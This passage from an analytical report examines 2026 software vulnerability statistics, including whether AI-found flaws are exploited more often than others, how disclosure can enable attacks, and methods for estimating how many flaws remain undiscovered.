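Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which uses a different catalogue, counts 21,667 disclosures in the first half of 2026. That is 8% more than in the previous period, compared with the 45% growth in CVEs that VulnCheck found.

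Researchers could test whether better searching or new code explains the rise in CVEs by taking a random sample of this year's CVEs in open-source software and checking how old each faulty line is. If most of the lines were years old, better searching would explain most of the rise. To test for looser counting, reviewers could judge how many of the sampled CVEs describe real vulnerabilities.

### How many of the flaws attackers have used

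Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, looked at whether attackers use AI-found flaws more often than other flaws. Garrity combined a list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list of AI-assisted discoveries kept by researchers at Berkeley, for a total of 1,061 flaws. Fourteen of these (1.3%) were in VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, compared with about 1.4% of all CVEs.

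With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the exploitation rate of AI-found flaws runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The true rate could be half the general figure or one and a half times as high, so the data don't establish whether it is higher or lower. Garrity also finds no sign in the data that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws that VulnCheck first learned were under attack in the first half of 2026 (495) divided by the number of CVEs published in those six months (roughly 35,000). Many of the 495 flaws date from before 2026. The table regroups the ages given in the full version of the study, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

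| Time from publication to first evidence of an attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

Without the 148 oldest flaws, at most 347 remain, or about 1% of the CVEs published in the period. The share would be lower if many of the 156 flaws in the row above date from 2025. Most AI-found flaws are presumably recent, so it would be fairer to compare them only with other new flaws, which might show that attackers used the AI-found ones somewhat more often. VulnCheck hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

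Even if there were such a difference, the choice of software might explain it. According to SOCRadar, 4.9% of Cisco's recent CVEs are in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, compared with 0.03% of Linux's. If an agent mostly searched products like Cisco's, a high share of the flaws it found would be exploited, whatever method it used.

Incomplete attribution makes any real difference between the two groups harder to see. The 1,061 flaws equal only about 3% of the CVEs published in those six months. If AI helped find even a quarter of those CVEs, Garrity's lists would contain about one in eight of the AI-found flaws. The rest would be in the group that is supposed to represent all flaws, making the two groups more alike.

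The study also ran only through the end of June. Glasswing had started in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak in May, so many of the flaws they found had been public for only a few weeks, if at all. In the table, 61% of the flaws had been public for more than a month before anyone saw evidence of an attack. Garrity acknowledges that it will take time to learn how many of the newest flaws attackers use.

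Later figures are less reassuring than the July headlines about the study. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers used in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Cornelißen reported in November that VulnCheck still put the share of CVEs exploited at about 1.4%. It isn't clear whether this is a new calculation, but if the share stayed the same while the number of CVEs doubled, the number of exploited flaws would also have doubled.

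The number of exploited flaws also differs by source. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counts 495 and Flashpoint counts 239. By Flashpoint's count, the US government's catalogue has 82.

### From flaws found to harm prevented

Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, told CyberScoop (2026) that AI is "creating larger haystacks, but it isn’t finding more needles", meaning that few of the new flaws will affect most organisations. Narang may be right, but low exploitation rates can't prove it, because a flaw that a vendor fixed in time looks the same in the public record as one that no attacker would have used. VulnCheck's 1,047 AI-found flaws with no known attack could include both kinds, in unknown proportions.

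Finding a flaw can also lead to attacks. An agent from the company Hacktron AI found CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within a week. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, because this is easier than finding new flaws. Some of the 14 exploited flaws in VulnCheck's study may therefore be ones that attackers learned about from the disclosure. The benefit of finding a flaw is the difference between two amounts:

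net harm prevented = harm from attacks that the fix stopped − harm from attacks that the disclosure made possible

The CVE catalogue doesn't record how much harm a fix prevents or how much it causes. Both depend on how quickly users install the fix, because a patch protects only the machines that have it, but any attacker can study it. A company that finds thousands of flaws in software its customers rarely update could do more harm than good, even if every finding is correct.

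Data on breaches would be more direct evidence. Investigators would have to record which flaw the attackers used, whether a patch existed and how long it had been available. A good test would compare programs that agents searched early with similar programs that they searched a year later. If attackers broke in less often through the first group during that year, the searching probably helped. Comparing breaches before and after 2026 wouldn't be enough, because attackers also have AI, and breaches could rise even while red-teaming agents were preventing many others. The main obstacle to collecting this data is that many victims keep quiet or never learn how the attacker got in.

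Researchers could also estimate how many flaws remain in old code by having two teams search the same version of a program independently. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 50 are probably about half of all the flaws, for a total of about 100. Together the teams found 80, leaving about 20. If the researchers fixed the 80 and repeated the exercise a year later with better tools, they could check the estimate of 20.

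This method assumes that a flaw one team finds is no easier than average for the other team to find. Two agents built on similar models would probably find too many of the same flaws, which would make the estimate of what remains too low. At least one team should therefore search differently, for example by using human auditors. curl would be a good project to try this on, since its maintainers could judge both teams' findings in public.
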